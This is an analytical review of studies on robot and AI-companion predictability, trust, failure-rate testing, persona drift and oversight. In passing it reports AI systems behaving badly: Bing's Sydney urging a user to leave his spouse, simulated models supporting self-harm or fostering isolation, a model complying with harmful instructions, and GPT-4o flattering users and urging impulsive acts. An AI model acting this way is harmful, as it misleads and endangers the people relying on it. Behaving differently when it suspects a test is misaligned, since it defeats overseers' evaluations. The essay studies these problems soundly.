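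People found the contradictory robot clearly more human-like and likeable than the one that only spoke, but the speech-only robot also stood completely still. The robot whose gestures matched its speech is a fairer comparison. The contradictory robot tended to score higher than that one too, but only the difference in how much people wanted to live with it was statistically significant, and only barely. Participants had almost no experience of robots and spent about five minutes with this one. Someone who lived with it for a month might find its cheekiness less amusing.

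Cheating can have a similar effect. In *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, Hart describes an experiment that he, Short and colleagues ran at Yale in 2010. A robot played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with each person, playing fairly with some and cheating with others, in one version on three rounds. People who played a cheating robot thought the game was less fair and less honest, but they found the robot more engaging and were more likely to treat it as acting on its own intentions.

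People may have seen more of a mind in the cheating robot for reasons other than its unpredictability. Cheating is rare and surprising, but it also has an obvious purpose, and people may be especially alert to it. A robot that occasionally lost on purpose when it was about to win would be just as surprising. If people saw less of a mind in that robot than in the cheating one, their sensitivity to cheating would explain the difference. Either way, players didn't need to think the robot was honest to enjoy the game.

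### A robot that disobeys

The clearest evidence against unpredictable robots comes from an experiment that Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, conducted with 24 students and university staff. Each participant gave spoken commands such as "turn left" to a Lego robot, steering it to four checkpoints and getting it to shoot four balls at a target. A hidden operator controlled the robot. Everyone played one round with a humanoid robot and one with a plain vehicle, and both rounds used the same one of four behaviours:

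| | Gets the right result | Gets the wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Obeys every command | Always turns the wrong way for one particular command |
| Unpredictable | Makes an error on 30% of commands, but corrects it at once | Makes an error on 30% of commands and leaves it uncorrected |

The study assigned six people to each behaviour and analysed 23 in total, after excluding one because the robot's batteries died. People with a predictable robot finished faster, gave fewer commands and waited longer between them. They also spent longer on a tedious task in which they compared pairs of tones, supposedly to improve the robot's hearing. The tones always differed, and the task ended when the participant judged a pair to be the same. Mubin and Bartneck concluded that people are more patient with a predictable robot and more willing to help it.

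The waiting times are doubtful evidence of patience. A robot that drives the wrong way needs an immediate correction, so even a patient person would give the next command quickly. The tone task is a better measure because the robot's driving could not affect it directly, but its result is borderline. Mubin and Bartneck report a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if predictability had no effect) of 0.05, but their test statistic (F = 4.04 with 22 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of nearly 0.06. Also, 23 people in four groups should leave 19 degrees of freedom, not 22.

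Participants also tended to see the unpredictable robots as more human, but this result was not statistically significant either (p = 0.07), so the evidence for it is about as strong as the evidence that unpredictability made people less patient. The humanoid body made no difference to people's patience or to how human the robot seemed, perhaps because some participants saw both machines as just Lego robots.

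The experiment is more convincing about consistent faults. Some people whose robot always turned the wrong way for one command stopped using that command. People could not avoid random errors this way. But avoiding the command also reduced the number of errors, so the predictable robots probably made fewer mistakes overall, which may partly explain people's impatience with the unpredictable ones.

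### Servants and playmates

Mubin and Bartneck suggest that studies disagree because the robots had different roles, and that people enjoy unpredictability in a playmate but dislike it in a servant. Their own robot was a servant, and people wanted it to do as it was told. They contrast this with earlier work in which an unpredictable robot was more engaging in a competitive task. They also cite research in which users of Sony's robot dog Aibo enjoyed its unpredictable behaviour.

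A simple calculation shows when this would be true. If a robot does what the user expects with probability p, the average value of its next action is

V = p × g + (1 − p) × s

where g is the value of the expected action and s is the value of a surprise. Making the robot less predictable improves matters only if s is greater than g. In the Lego game, a surprise was a wrong turn that cost time, so s was well below g. In a familiar game, the expected move may be dull and a new one fun, which would put s above g.

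The value of a robot's surprises depends on their consequences, which its role doesn't always determine. Honda's robot was a household assistant, yet people liked it at least as much when its gestures were unreliable. It still told them the right answer, and a misplaced sieve did no harm. If it had been helping someone sort medicines, the same gestures would probably have been alarming. A robot playmate's surprises can also be unwelcome, for instance if it cheats for money.

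Evidence about the robot dog Aibo suggests that owners may tolerate some unpredictability, but it doesn't settle whether people trust a robot they can't predict. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, note that people often relate to Aibo as a pet, for example as something that needs training. Dog owners expect some disobedience, so an Aibo that ignores a command may seem stubborn, while a Lego vehicle that does the same would seem broken. If so, Aibo's owners are enjoying superficial variation in the behavior of a familiar character. But people who buy a robot dog have chosen that kind of companion, so they may be more tolerant than students who meet a robot in a laboratory.

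Aibo and the Lego robot were also different machines, used for different tasks by different people. Rivalry may explain some of the results too. Mubin and Bartneck cite a study in which people were more engaged when a robot competed with them but more sociable and helpful when it collaborated. A fair test would give everyone the same unpredictable robot and tell half of them it was an assistant and the other half that it was a playmate. Mubin and Bartneck planned to vary the role this way in later work.

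Many companions provide both company and practical help. ElliQ, for example, chats with older adults and reminds them to take their medication. The same user could enjoy an unexpected story but be harmed by a missed reminder. No single level of predictability suits all of such a product's functions, so it is more useful to ask which of them can vary.

### Liking a machine without good reason to trust it

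In these experiments, people often found a robot likeable or human without having good grounds to rely on it, as with the kitchen robot and the cheating robot. People can also see a mind in something without liking it. Waytz describes experiments by Morewedge in which people played money games against an unknown opponent. They were more likely to think the opponent was acting intentionally, and was not just a computer, after losing money or receiving an unfair share.

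In two experiments by Christoforakos and colleagues, people trusted a robot more when it seemed competent and well-intentioned. In the first, 155 people watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, playing a shell game, guessing which of three shells hid an object. Pepper guessed correctly either three times out of four or once out of four, and people trusted the more accurate robot more. In the second, which had 157 participants, people trusted the robot more when its intentions matched those of the human player. Giving the robot a name, a voice and gestures did not significantly change either effect.

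The first experiment also separates predictability from performance, although the researchers didn't design it to. If the two success rates are the robots' true odds, both robots have the same entropy, about 0.81 bits per guess, so an observer who knew the odds could predict either equally well. People still trusted the first robot more, so they didn't need a difference in predictability to trust one more than the other. But four rounds are too few to learn the odds properly, so the result doesn't show that predictability is irrelevant to trust.

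Social gestures may also make people react worse to a robot's errors. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes research at Drexel University that measured people's choices, answers, brain activity and oxytocin levels. When Pepper made errors, people trusted and relied on it less whether or not it used social gestures. Exploratory results suggested that errors counted more against the expressive version, because people seemed to process its mistakes more like a personal offence than a technical fault. Companion users who are hurt by a dismissive reply may be reacting similarly.

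Humanlike features can increase trust when nothing has gone wrong. Chicago Booth describes a driving-simulator experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley in which some people drove themselves, some rode in a silent self-driving car, and some rode in one called Iris, which had a woman's voice. The people who rode in Iris rated the car as more intelligent and trustworthy than the other groups did. A name and a pleasant voice don't make a car drive better, so some of this extra trust may have been unwarranted. But Iris also announced what it was about to do, such as slowing down because another car had moved into the lane, and this warning gave passengers a good reason to feel safer.

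Iris combined a human manner with greater predictability, and people trusted it more. The kitchen robot became a less dependable guide but seemed more human, and people liked it more. The experimenters did not ask whether people would rely on it again. A company that measured only how much users liked a companion could easily mistake that liking for trust.

### How far the findings apply to chatbots

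The most obvious limitation is the small samples. In Mubin and Bartneck's experiment, about a dozen people had a predictable robot and about a dozen had an unpredictable one. A comparison of that size has about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as Hancock and colleagues' average of 0.71. An 80% chance would require about 32 people per group. Small studies can also exaggerate the effects they find, because only unusually large differences reach significance.

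Short encounters are also a problem because they mostly measure first impressions. Someone who has received nine correct instructions from a robot can rule out a failure rate above 28% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 10% or 20%. Phillips and de Visser expect people to see more human qualities in robots when robots are new to them, and fewer as they learn how the machines work. An effect that depends on novelty might disappear within weeks, but users may keep a companion for years.

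Several experiments also involved no real encounter with a robot. Eyssel and colleagues' participants only expected to meet one, and Christoforakos and colleagues' watched one on video. Mubin and Bartneck criticise earlier research for relying on questionnaires, a pet dog, or a picture of a robot with some text. A person watching a video loses nothing when the robot makes a mistake, so they are barely vulnerable in the way Lee and See's definition of trust requires.

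A robot told to turn left either does so or fails, but a companion chatbot can answer "I had a bad day" in many good ways. The robot results probably apply fairly well when a companion forgets an appointment or gives a wrong date. They are much less useful for predicting how people will react to a new joke or an unexpected opinion, because none of the experiments here varied a robot's behaviour between equally good alternatives and then measured trust.

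The tendency to see a mind in a machine is more likely to carry over to AI companions. Phillips and de Visser point out that people attribute intentions and personalities even to computers that nobody designed to seem human, and a companion also has a name, a backstory and fluent speech. They give the example of a robot that backs away when someone approaches. One person may think it is frightened, while another may think it is politely making room.

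Users can easily draw such explanations from a companion's persona. If the companion suddenly replies coldly after an update, a user may decide that it is tired or jealous and try to cheer it up. That explanation makes the reply seem less mysterious, but it gives the user less reason to suspect or report a fault.

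## Which kind of predictability does oversight need?

If users explain away a companion's cold replies, someone else has to notice when it has gone wrong. Overseers need to know how often a companion produces each kind of unacceptable reply, in what circumstances, and whether those rates still hold. They rarely need to predict the next reply. When replies vary randomly, more tests are needed to measure the rates. An untracked change in the companion invalidates earlier measurements, however many tests were run.

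### How researchers define predictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the predictability of AI as the extent to which people can anticipate "key validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. One of its examples is a language model that writes a marketing speech. The client wants the speech to be original, or even surprising, but needs to predict whether it will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade people to buy. Similarly, an AI companion's jokes can be surprising as long as they stay within the companion's limits.

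The paper measures unpredictability by how wrong the best available forecast is. In a simple case this is

U = min E[(f − v)²]

where v is 1 if the reply turns out to be acceptable and 0 if it doesn't, and f is the probability that a forecaster gave in advance. E is the average over many replies, and min selects the best forecasting method the overseer can afford. If a reply is acceptable with probability p and nothing else helps to tell good replies from bad ones, the lowest possible error is p(1 − p). For a p of 0.7 that is 0.21, even for a forecaster who knows the odds exactly.

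Unlike entropy, this measure depends on the content of the replies. The companion with four harmless greetings scores 0 because every greeting is acceptable, and the one that is cruel 1% of the time scores about 0.01. But a companion that is always cruel also scores 0, so *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends balancing predictability against performance.

Failures that follow a pattern are easier to manage. The paper imagines six self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One performs worse on more winding roads, so passengers can tell in advance when to avoid it, while another's failures follow no simple pattern. The paper uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which a system predictably works. A companion that fails only when users mention a bereavement has a clear envelope, and its maker could direct those conversations elsewhere.

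Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four parts. These are consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and safety, which means limiting the harm when something fails. They use "predictability" more narrowly, for whether a system can tell when it is likely to fail. To measure how consistent the outcomes are, they run each task several times and average

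(2p − 1)²

over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. Both have the same accuracy, but developers can fix the first agent's failures or keep it away from those tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on general assistant and customer service tasks, and found that over two years accuracy had improved greatly but reliability only slightly. The agents were more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order of those actions, so an observer could predict the mix of actions fairly well but not which would come next. These were task agents, so the scores don't apply directly to companions. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that gives the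 same ideas every time isn't very useful.

### Testing before release

Before release, testers need to know how often the companion will break each of its limits in ordinary use. Suppose the true failure rate is p and they run n independent conversations. The probability of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If all n conversations are clean, the testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean conversations. Even then, a companion that has a million conversations a day could still fail up to 100 times a day.

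Public safety tests are much smaller than this. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the largest of eight test suites has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect result rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 700. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of completing a 313-prompt suite without a harmful reply. This method is impractical for verifying very strict limits. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs.

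Moods add to the cost. Suppose a companion has twenty equally common moods and testers spread their 30,000 conversations across all of them. If every conversation is clean, the overall failure rate is still below 1 in 10,000. But each mood has had only 1,500 conversations, which rules out rates above 1 in 500. The overall average offers little protection to someone whose companion spends a week in its worst mood. The number of clean conversations therefore depends on what the testers want to establish:

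| What testers want to keep below 1 in 10,000 | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| The overall failure rate, with moods mixed as in ordinary use | 30,000 |
| The rate in each of 20 moods, with 95% confidence for each mood | 600,000 |
| The rate in all 20 moods, with 95% confidence that every limit holds | 1.2 million |
| The rate for each combination of five traits with four settings each | 31 million |

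The third figure is double the second because twenty separate tests give twenty chances of a lucky result.

Researchers have found ways to reduce these numbers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad reply. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast failures for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) aims to estimate how often a failure happens where it is rare by measuring it where it is common. Either method could make it practical to test a companion with many moods, but the estimates apply to a particular model and would need redoing if that model changed.

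The 3/n rule also holds only if the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Thirty thousand first-day chats are weak evidence of how a companion will behave once it has six months of memories. Rabanser and colleagues point out that engineers traditionally calculate reliability from a clear definition of failure, a known pattern of use and fixed operating conditions, and that AI agents currently lack all three. Failure is especially hard to define for companions, because a jealous outburst is in character for a "yandere" but a serious fault in a companion meant for comfort.

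### When the companion changes after testing

A test result describes only the companion that was there to be tested. If the persona then changes, its new failure rate could be anything, and even a billion clean conversations with the old version would not limit it. The old result is useful only if someone also knows how large the change was. Let d be the most by which the change alters the probability of any group of replies. Then

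p_new ≤ p_old + d

If the old failure rate was at most 1 in 10,000 and a change affects 1% of replies (d = 1%), the new rate could be as high as about 1 in 100, or a hundred times the old limit. Showing that d is small enough to ignore would probably take about as much work as testing the new version from scratch.

A companion's persona can change without invalidating its test results, as long as somebody has tested the version in use. A companion that grows up through five fixed stages needs about 150,000 clean conversations, 30,000 for each stage, and the results remain valid as the user moves from one stage to the next. A companion that drifts has no fixed list of stages to test, and each user's companion may drift in a different direction.

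### Monitoring a companion and investigating incidents

After release, monitors need to know the normal failure rate to recognise an abnormal one. For a large company, randomness is only a small obstacle. If a companion sends a million replies a day and fails once in 10,000, the company should see about 100 failures a day, give or take 10. A rise to 200 would be obvious within a day. A single user who gets 100 replies a day would see a failure about every 100 days before the change and every 50 days after it, and could hardly tell the difference.

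Drift in individual companions is harder for the company to see. Suppose 1% of companions drift until they fail ten times as often as before. Daily failures rise only from 100 to 109, which is within normal variation. To find the problem quickly, the company would have to compare groups of companions with one another, or each companion with its own past. Both examples also assume that the monitoring software detects every failure, which is optimistic.

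Rabanser and colleagues describe an obvious case of drift. Soon after Microsoft launched a preview of Bing Chat in 2023, users and journalists reported that its persona, known internally as Sydney, drifted during long conversations. It sometimes became hostile or expressed emotional attachment, and it told one user to leave his spouse. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length, which kept the system closer to the conditions in which it behaved acceptably.

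An investigator looking for the cause of an incident needs good records more than predictions. If the company has kept the model version, instructions, memory and conversation, the investigator can send the same message repeatedly and count the bad replies. A reply with a 1% chance of occurring each time has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 attempts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) turns this into a measure of risk, the number of replies a model gives to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. Prompts with a low number need stronger safety checks.

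Random replies are therefore not a serious problem for an investigation. Saving the random numbers behind a reply might allow an exact replay, but Rabanser and colleagues got different results from repeated runs even when they set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. They list rounding in the calculations and the number of other users on the server among the possible reasons. A persona change is more serious, because if the company has since replaced the model or overwritten the memory, the investigator is questioning a different companion.

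### Correcting faults and deciding whether to rely on a companion

A developer who corrects a fault needs to predict how the correction will affect both that fault and everything else. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE)* points out that a sample of 2,000 outputs from a model typically contains no failures. That isn't enough to estimate the failure rate, so the developer can't tell whether further training made failures rarer. If a fix halved a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 470,000 conversations before the fix and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the persona also drifted in the meantime, the developer couldn't tell whether the fix or the drift caused the improvement.

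A user who relies on a companion for medication reminders needs to know how often it misses one, and a user who wants comfort after bad news needs to know how often it responds harshly. Neither needs to know exactly what it will say. But an experiment with a computer game suggests that users may be poor judges of these rates.

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) had 119 students play a game that involved landing a spaceship between two flags. The students then watched the first half to three-quarters of recorded landings by an AI system and a person, and predicted which landings would succeed. The researchers had adjusted the game so that the AI and people performed equally well.

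| Correct predictions | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Landings that succeeded | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Landings that failed | 54.2% | 65.9% |

The students predicted the AI system's failures barely better than guessing, which would have been right about half the time. They also didn't realise that they were worse at predicting the AI system than at predicting a person. These figures come from students who knew whether the AI system or a person was flying, but the gap was similar among those who didn't. A likely explanation is that the AI system used an unfamiliar technique, coming down outside the flags and sliding across the ground between them.

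The students received no feedback on their predictions, whereas companion users get some every day. Users should therefore get better at predicting a companion over time, as long as it stays the same. If its persona changes, their experience may make them confident in predictions that no longer hold.

### What developers say about stability

Two large developers have published documents about how their models should behave, and both distinguish a changeable style from more stable principles. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude should have a "fundamentally stable" character and values but can adapt its tone, such as by being more playful in casual conversation. Anthropic expects a stable identity to make Claude's behaviour predictable. It also wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Claude behaved differently when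 it suspected a test, failure rates from tests would not apply to ordinary use, even if the model had not changed.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who may override them. Nobody outside the company can override the most important safety rules, while a user can change the model's tone just by writing in a different style. Truthfulness and objectivity lie in between. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users can change these only with an explicit instruction, because they shouldn't "quietly drift". It adds that a public description of intended behaviour helps people tell whether something is "a bug or a feature". People who investigate AI companions need a similar description to tell a fault from part of the companion's character.

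These documents describe what the companies intend, so they aren't evidence that the models are stable. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. It also says that training can teach them unintended behaviour and can't cover every situation. Anthropic admits that its commercial incentives might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. OpenAI has promised to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

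Such promises don't necessarily apply to companions that other companies build on these models. OpenAI commits to limiting personalisation in its own consumer products so that it can override only the lowest-ranking principles in the Model Spec. It encourages outside developers to set the same limit, but the 2025 version of the Spec doesn't require them to.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that market demand undermines oversight has four premises:

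1. Users want a certain kind of variation.
2. Companies gain by supplying that variation, so they supply it.
3. That variation makes what overseers know about failure rates invalid.
4. Oversight can't work without valid failure rates.

The conclusion follows only if the first three premises are true of the same kind of variation. Someone who supports the first with users' enjoyment of jokes and the third with the dangers of drift has not shown that there is a conflict. The fourth is true of most oversight tasks, although investigators can often manage with good records. The other three depend on the kind of variation:

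| Kind of variation | 1. Do users want it? | 2. Do companies gain by supplying it? | 3. Does it invalidate test results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New jokes, wording and topics | Many do | Plausibly, but no trial has isolated the effect | No |
| Moods from a fixed set | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence | No, but testing costs more |
| Growth through planned stages | Some do | Plausibly, since raising games sell growth | No, if testers cover every stage |
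| Drift | A minority want something close to it | Unknown | Yes |
| Updates by the provider | Many object when the persona changes | Yes, often for other reasons | Yes, until someone tests the new version |

No kind of variation clearly satisfies all three premises. Drift comes closest, but there is no good evidence that companies make money from it.

The market could weaken oversight even without demand for unpredictability. Users like a companion that remembers them, so a company may add memory, and the companion's behavior may drift as a side effect. Updates can also be profitable, as Meta's gains in engagement suggest, so a company may release one even if some users would have preferred the old persona.

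The third column is also based on the assumption that companies pay for the extra tests. A company with margins as thin as MiniMax's might add twenty moods without doing any more testing. Its results would still be valid, but they would rule out only much higher failure rates in each mood. Whether such variation harms oversight depends on who pays for the testing and whether anyone can require it.

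### Objections

Overseers need companions to be predictable, but they also need rules about what a companion may do, because a predictable companion can still be harmful. For example, it might beg every user not to leave. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants, and that companies could use good reliability scores to justify releasing a product too early. Predictability still matters because it makes harmful behavior easier to detect. A single test conversation would expose a companion that always begs, whereas one that begs once in 10,000 conversations would probably pass most tests.

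Varied behaviour can help testers find faults sooner. If a companion always gives the same reply to the same message, testers could miss a fault that a slightly different message would trigger, whereas if its replies vary, they will eventually see the rarer ones by repeating the message. But the company doesn't have to sell a more erratic product to get this benefit, because testers can reword their messages or raise the temperature. A failure rate measured at a high temperature, however, applies only to that temperature. Drift helps testers less, because the persona that produced a fault may no longer exist by the time they investigate it.

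The most persuasive objection is that people oversee nurses, teachers and carers without knowing what they will say next. Kandul and colleagues propose human predictability as the natural benchmark for AI, but students in their experiment failed to foresee about a third of a person's crashes. Requiring overseers to predict each of a companion's replies would set a far stricter standard than the one we apply to people.

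However, human character usually changes slowly enough for colleagues to notice, and a carer's bad day affects only a few people. An AI system's errors can repeat across many conversations, as Anthropic points out about Claude, and one update can change millions of companions overnight. It is also practical to hold companions to a stricter standard, because a company can test one in 30,000 conversations before release, which no employer can do with a nurse before the first shift. This only works if the company releases the version it tested.

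## Does a changing or engagement-trained personality become less reliable?

Researchers have shown that persona changes after testing can make a model behave worse. But the best-documented losses of reliability came from training that made models warmer or more flattering. Those models agreed with users more often, so their replies were probably easier to predict.

### How researchers measure a persona

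A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, which it computes afresh for every token. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues, a team that included a researcher from Anthropic, showed how to find a personality trait in these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Software prompts the model for some replies that show the trait and others that suppress it, then averages the activations for each group. The difference between the averages is the persona vector:

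v = h̄_trait − h̄_opposite

The score of any new reply is how far its activations, h, lie along that direction:

score = (h · v) / |v|

Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (5, 2) in flattering replies and (1, 5) in frank ones. The persona vector would be (4, −3), with a length of 5. The flattering average would score 2.8 and the frank average −2.2. A new reply with activations (4, 3) would score 1.4, which is closer to the flattering average.

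*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). Adding a vector to a model's activations brought out the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait. The vectors also predicted how further training would shift the model's personality. A developer could therefore compare a new version's scores on these vectors with the old version's before release, but only for traits that someone had thought to measure.

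In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to whole characters. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles ranging from consultant to ghost, and generated 1,200 replies for each role. The assistant axis runs from the average of these roles to the model's default persona, the helpful assistant its developer trained it to be. In all three models, this axis was close to the direction in which the characters differed most.

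An AI companion probably starts some way from the assistant end of this axis. In Gemma, "romantic" was one of the five traits least similar to the default persona. The maker of a companion designed as a girlfriend would therefore have to measure drift from that companion's own usual position, because a low score would not be a sign of drift.

### Which conversations move a model furthest

Lu and colleagues studied drift by simulating conversations of up to 15 turns, with another AI model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas. The models stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same in all three models, whichever of three AI systems played the user.

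Emotional disclosures and demands to describe what being an AI feels like were among the messages that moved models furthest from their default personality. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept them near it. Companion users often talk about their feelings, so these results suggest that companionship is one of the less stable uses of a language model.

A further experiment tested whether this movement affects behavior. The first turn of each conversation gave the model a role, and the second made a harmful request. Across 2,750 openings and 440 requests, the models complied more often when the opening had moved them further from the assistant end. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so this distance explained about 15–27% of the variation in harmful replies. The role itself also mattered, as the demon gave more harmful replies than the angel even though both were about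 equally far from the assistant end.

Some simulated conversations went wrong without any such instruction. In one, a distressed user became attached to Llama, which was cautious at first. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the model gradually presented itself as the user's romantic companion and eventually supported the user's thoughts of self-harm. In another, Qwen promised an isolated user that it would be there forever and did not suggest talking to anyone else.

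Much of what looks like drift may be a response to the user's latest message, and randomness doesn't seem to have been the main cause. The content of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back to its default persona. Testers can prepare for failures that depend on the subject, but a test made up of practical questions wouldn't reveal them.

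These results come from simulated users and fairly small open models that did not use step-by-step reasoning. They show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs in commercial companions.

### Drift towards the default

When a provider or user assigns a persona, it can drift back towards the model's default. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, tested this with 100 scripts of 100 user messages each. They ran each script three times on each of three models, once with instructions to be sarcastic, once with instructions to be cold, and once with no persona instructions. Another AI model rated the 90,000 replies on seven-point scales.

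| Model | Sarcastic persona: negative emotion compared with default, first 33 turns | Change over 100 turns | Cold persona: empathic language compared with default, first 33 turns | Change over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | +2.99 | −2.82 | −2.89 | +0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.05 | −0.08 | −3.23 | +0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | +3.10 | −2.88 | −2.61 | +0.63 |

All three models followed their instructions well at first. DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini then lost most of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. The cold persona became somewhat warmer in every model. Both personas faded faster in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health than in ones about entertainment.

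A user who chose a sarcastic friend would see this as a loss of character. But the model was moving towards a persona that its developer knows well, so its later replies may have been easier to predict and less likely to hurt anyone. It became less reliable in that it stopped following its instructions, which is different from becoming dangerous. The simulated user's messages were fixed in advance, so they never responded to the sarcasm. A real person who joked back might have kept it going.

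*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews possible causes of persona drift. As a conversation grows, the original instructions make up a smaller part of the text the model processes and may have less influence on it. Training that rewards agreeable replies may also pull the model towards politeness. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work, from 2024, that found significant drift within eight rounds in an older Llama model.

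In a separate test, Reani and colleagues instructed the same models to be harmful. GPT-4o mini refused in all 100 trials, and DeepSeek's service blocked all 100. Gemini complied every time, so its behaviour was predictable but unacceptable.

### Change through memory

Long-term memory can change a persona between conversations, and some software lets an AI agent rewrite the text that describes its own character. There is less research on this, and it is recent. Much of it concerns general-purpose agents.

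*Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment on whether restoring an agent's original description restores its original behaviour. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, started with a description that emphasised careful reasoning and openness about uncertainty. The experimenter edited the description and let the agent build up memories of users who preferred speed and confidence. The experimenter then restored the old description but kept the memories. The agent still showed much of its new manner, and its replies no longer matched its description. A company that resets a companion's instructions after a complaint might therefore fix only part of the problem.

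*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (October 2026) describes the opposite fault, in which an agent stopped acting as its persona after its software failed to reload the instructions that anchored it. The conversation history still contained the persona, but that wasn't enough to keep the agent in character. These two cases suggest that a stable persona needs both suitable memories and working instructions, although one is a preliminary experiment and the other a single incident.

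Builders often have no way of noticing such changes. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system in which users, other agents and automatic processes can edit each agent's persona file. The paper acknowledges that the system has no mechanism for detecting when these edits have made an agent unsuitable for its role.

*MicroVerse* (August 2026) offers a way to track how an agent changes. Each simulated agent has a fixed initial profile and a current one, both listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The agent can revise the current profile only after it has accumulated enough important memories, and the software saves a copy at regular intervals. An overseer could use these copies to find out when an agent dropped a moral boundary. However, the copies record only what the agent has written about itself, and the agent in *Layered Mutability* no longer behaved according to its description.

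*A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) points out that old memories can also make a persona more consistent and less able to change. A maker who wants the companion to grow would see this as a defect, but an overseer might welcome it.

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026), the most relevant study for companions, simulated 30 days of use by vulnerable children and other young users. Across six models, it found that short tests can overestimate long-term safety, but it doesn't show that a changing persona caused the decline in safety.

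### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

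The main cause of the flattery was probably training on what users liked. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

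The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so running more of the same tests would not have helped.

A flattering companion can be easy to predict and still be a poor source of advice. Suppose a user's opinions are right 70% of the time, and consider two hypothetical companions:

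| | Frank companion | Flattering companion |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the user is right | 95% | 99% |
| Agrees when the user is wrong | 20% | 90% |
| Agrees overall | 72.5% | 96.3% |
| Chance the user is right, if the companion agrees | 92% | 72% |

The flattering companion's answers are much easier to guess. But its agreement raises the chance that the user is right from 70% to only 72%, so the user learns almost nothing from it.

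Unpredictability still contributed to the incident, because OpenAI did not foresee how the combined changes would affect the model. It also did not announce the update in advance, because it expected the difference to be subtle. OpenAI has since promised to treat personality problems as a reason to delay a release, even if trial users like the new version.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

Training a model only to sound friendlier can also lead to flattery. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies. They then compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common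 misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |

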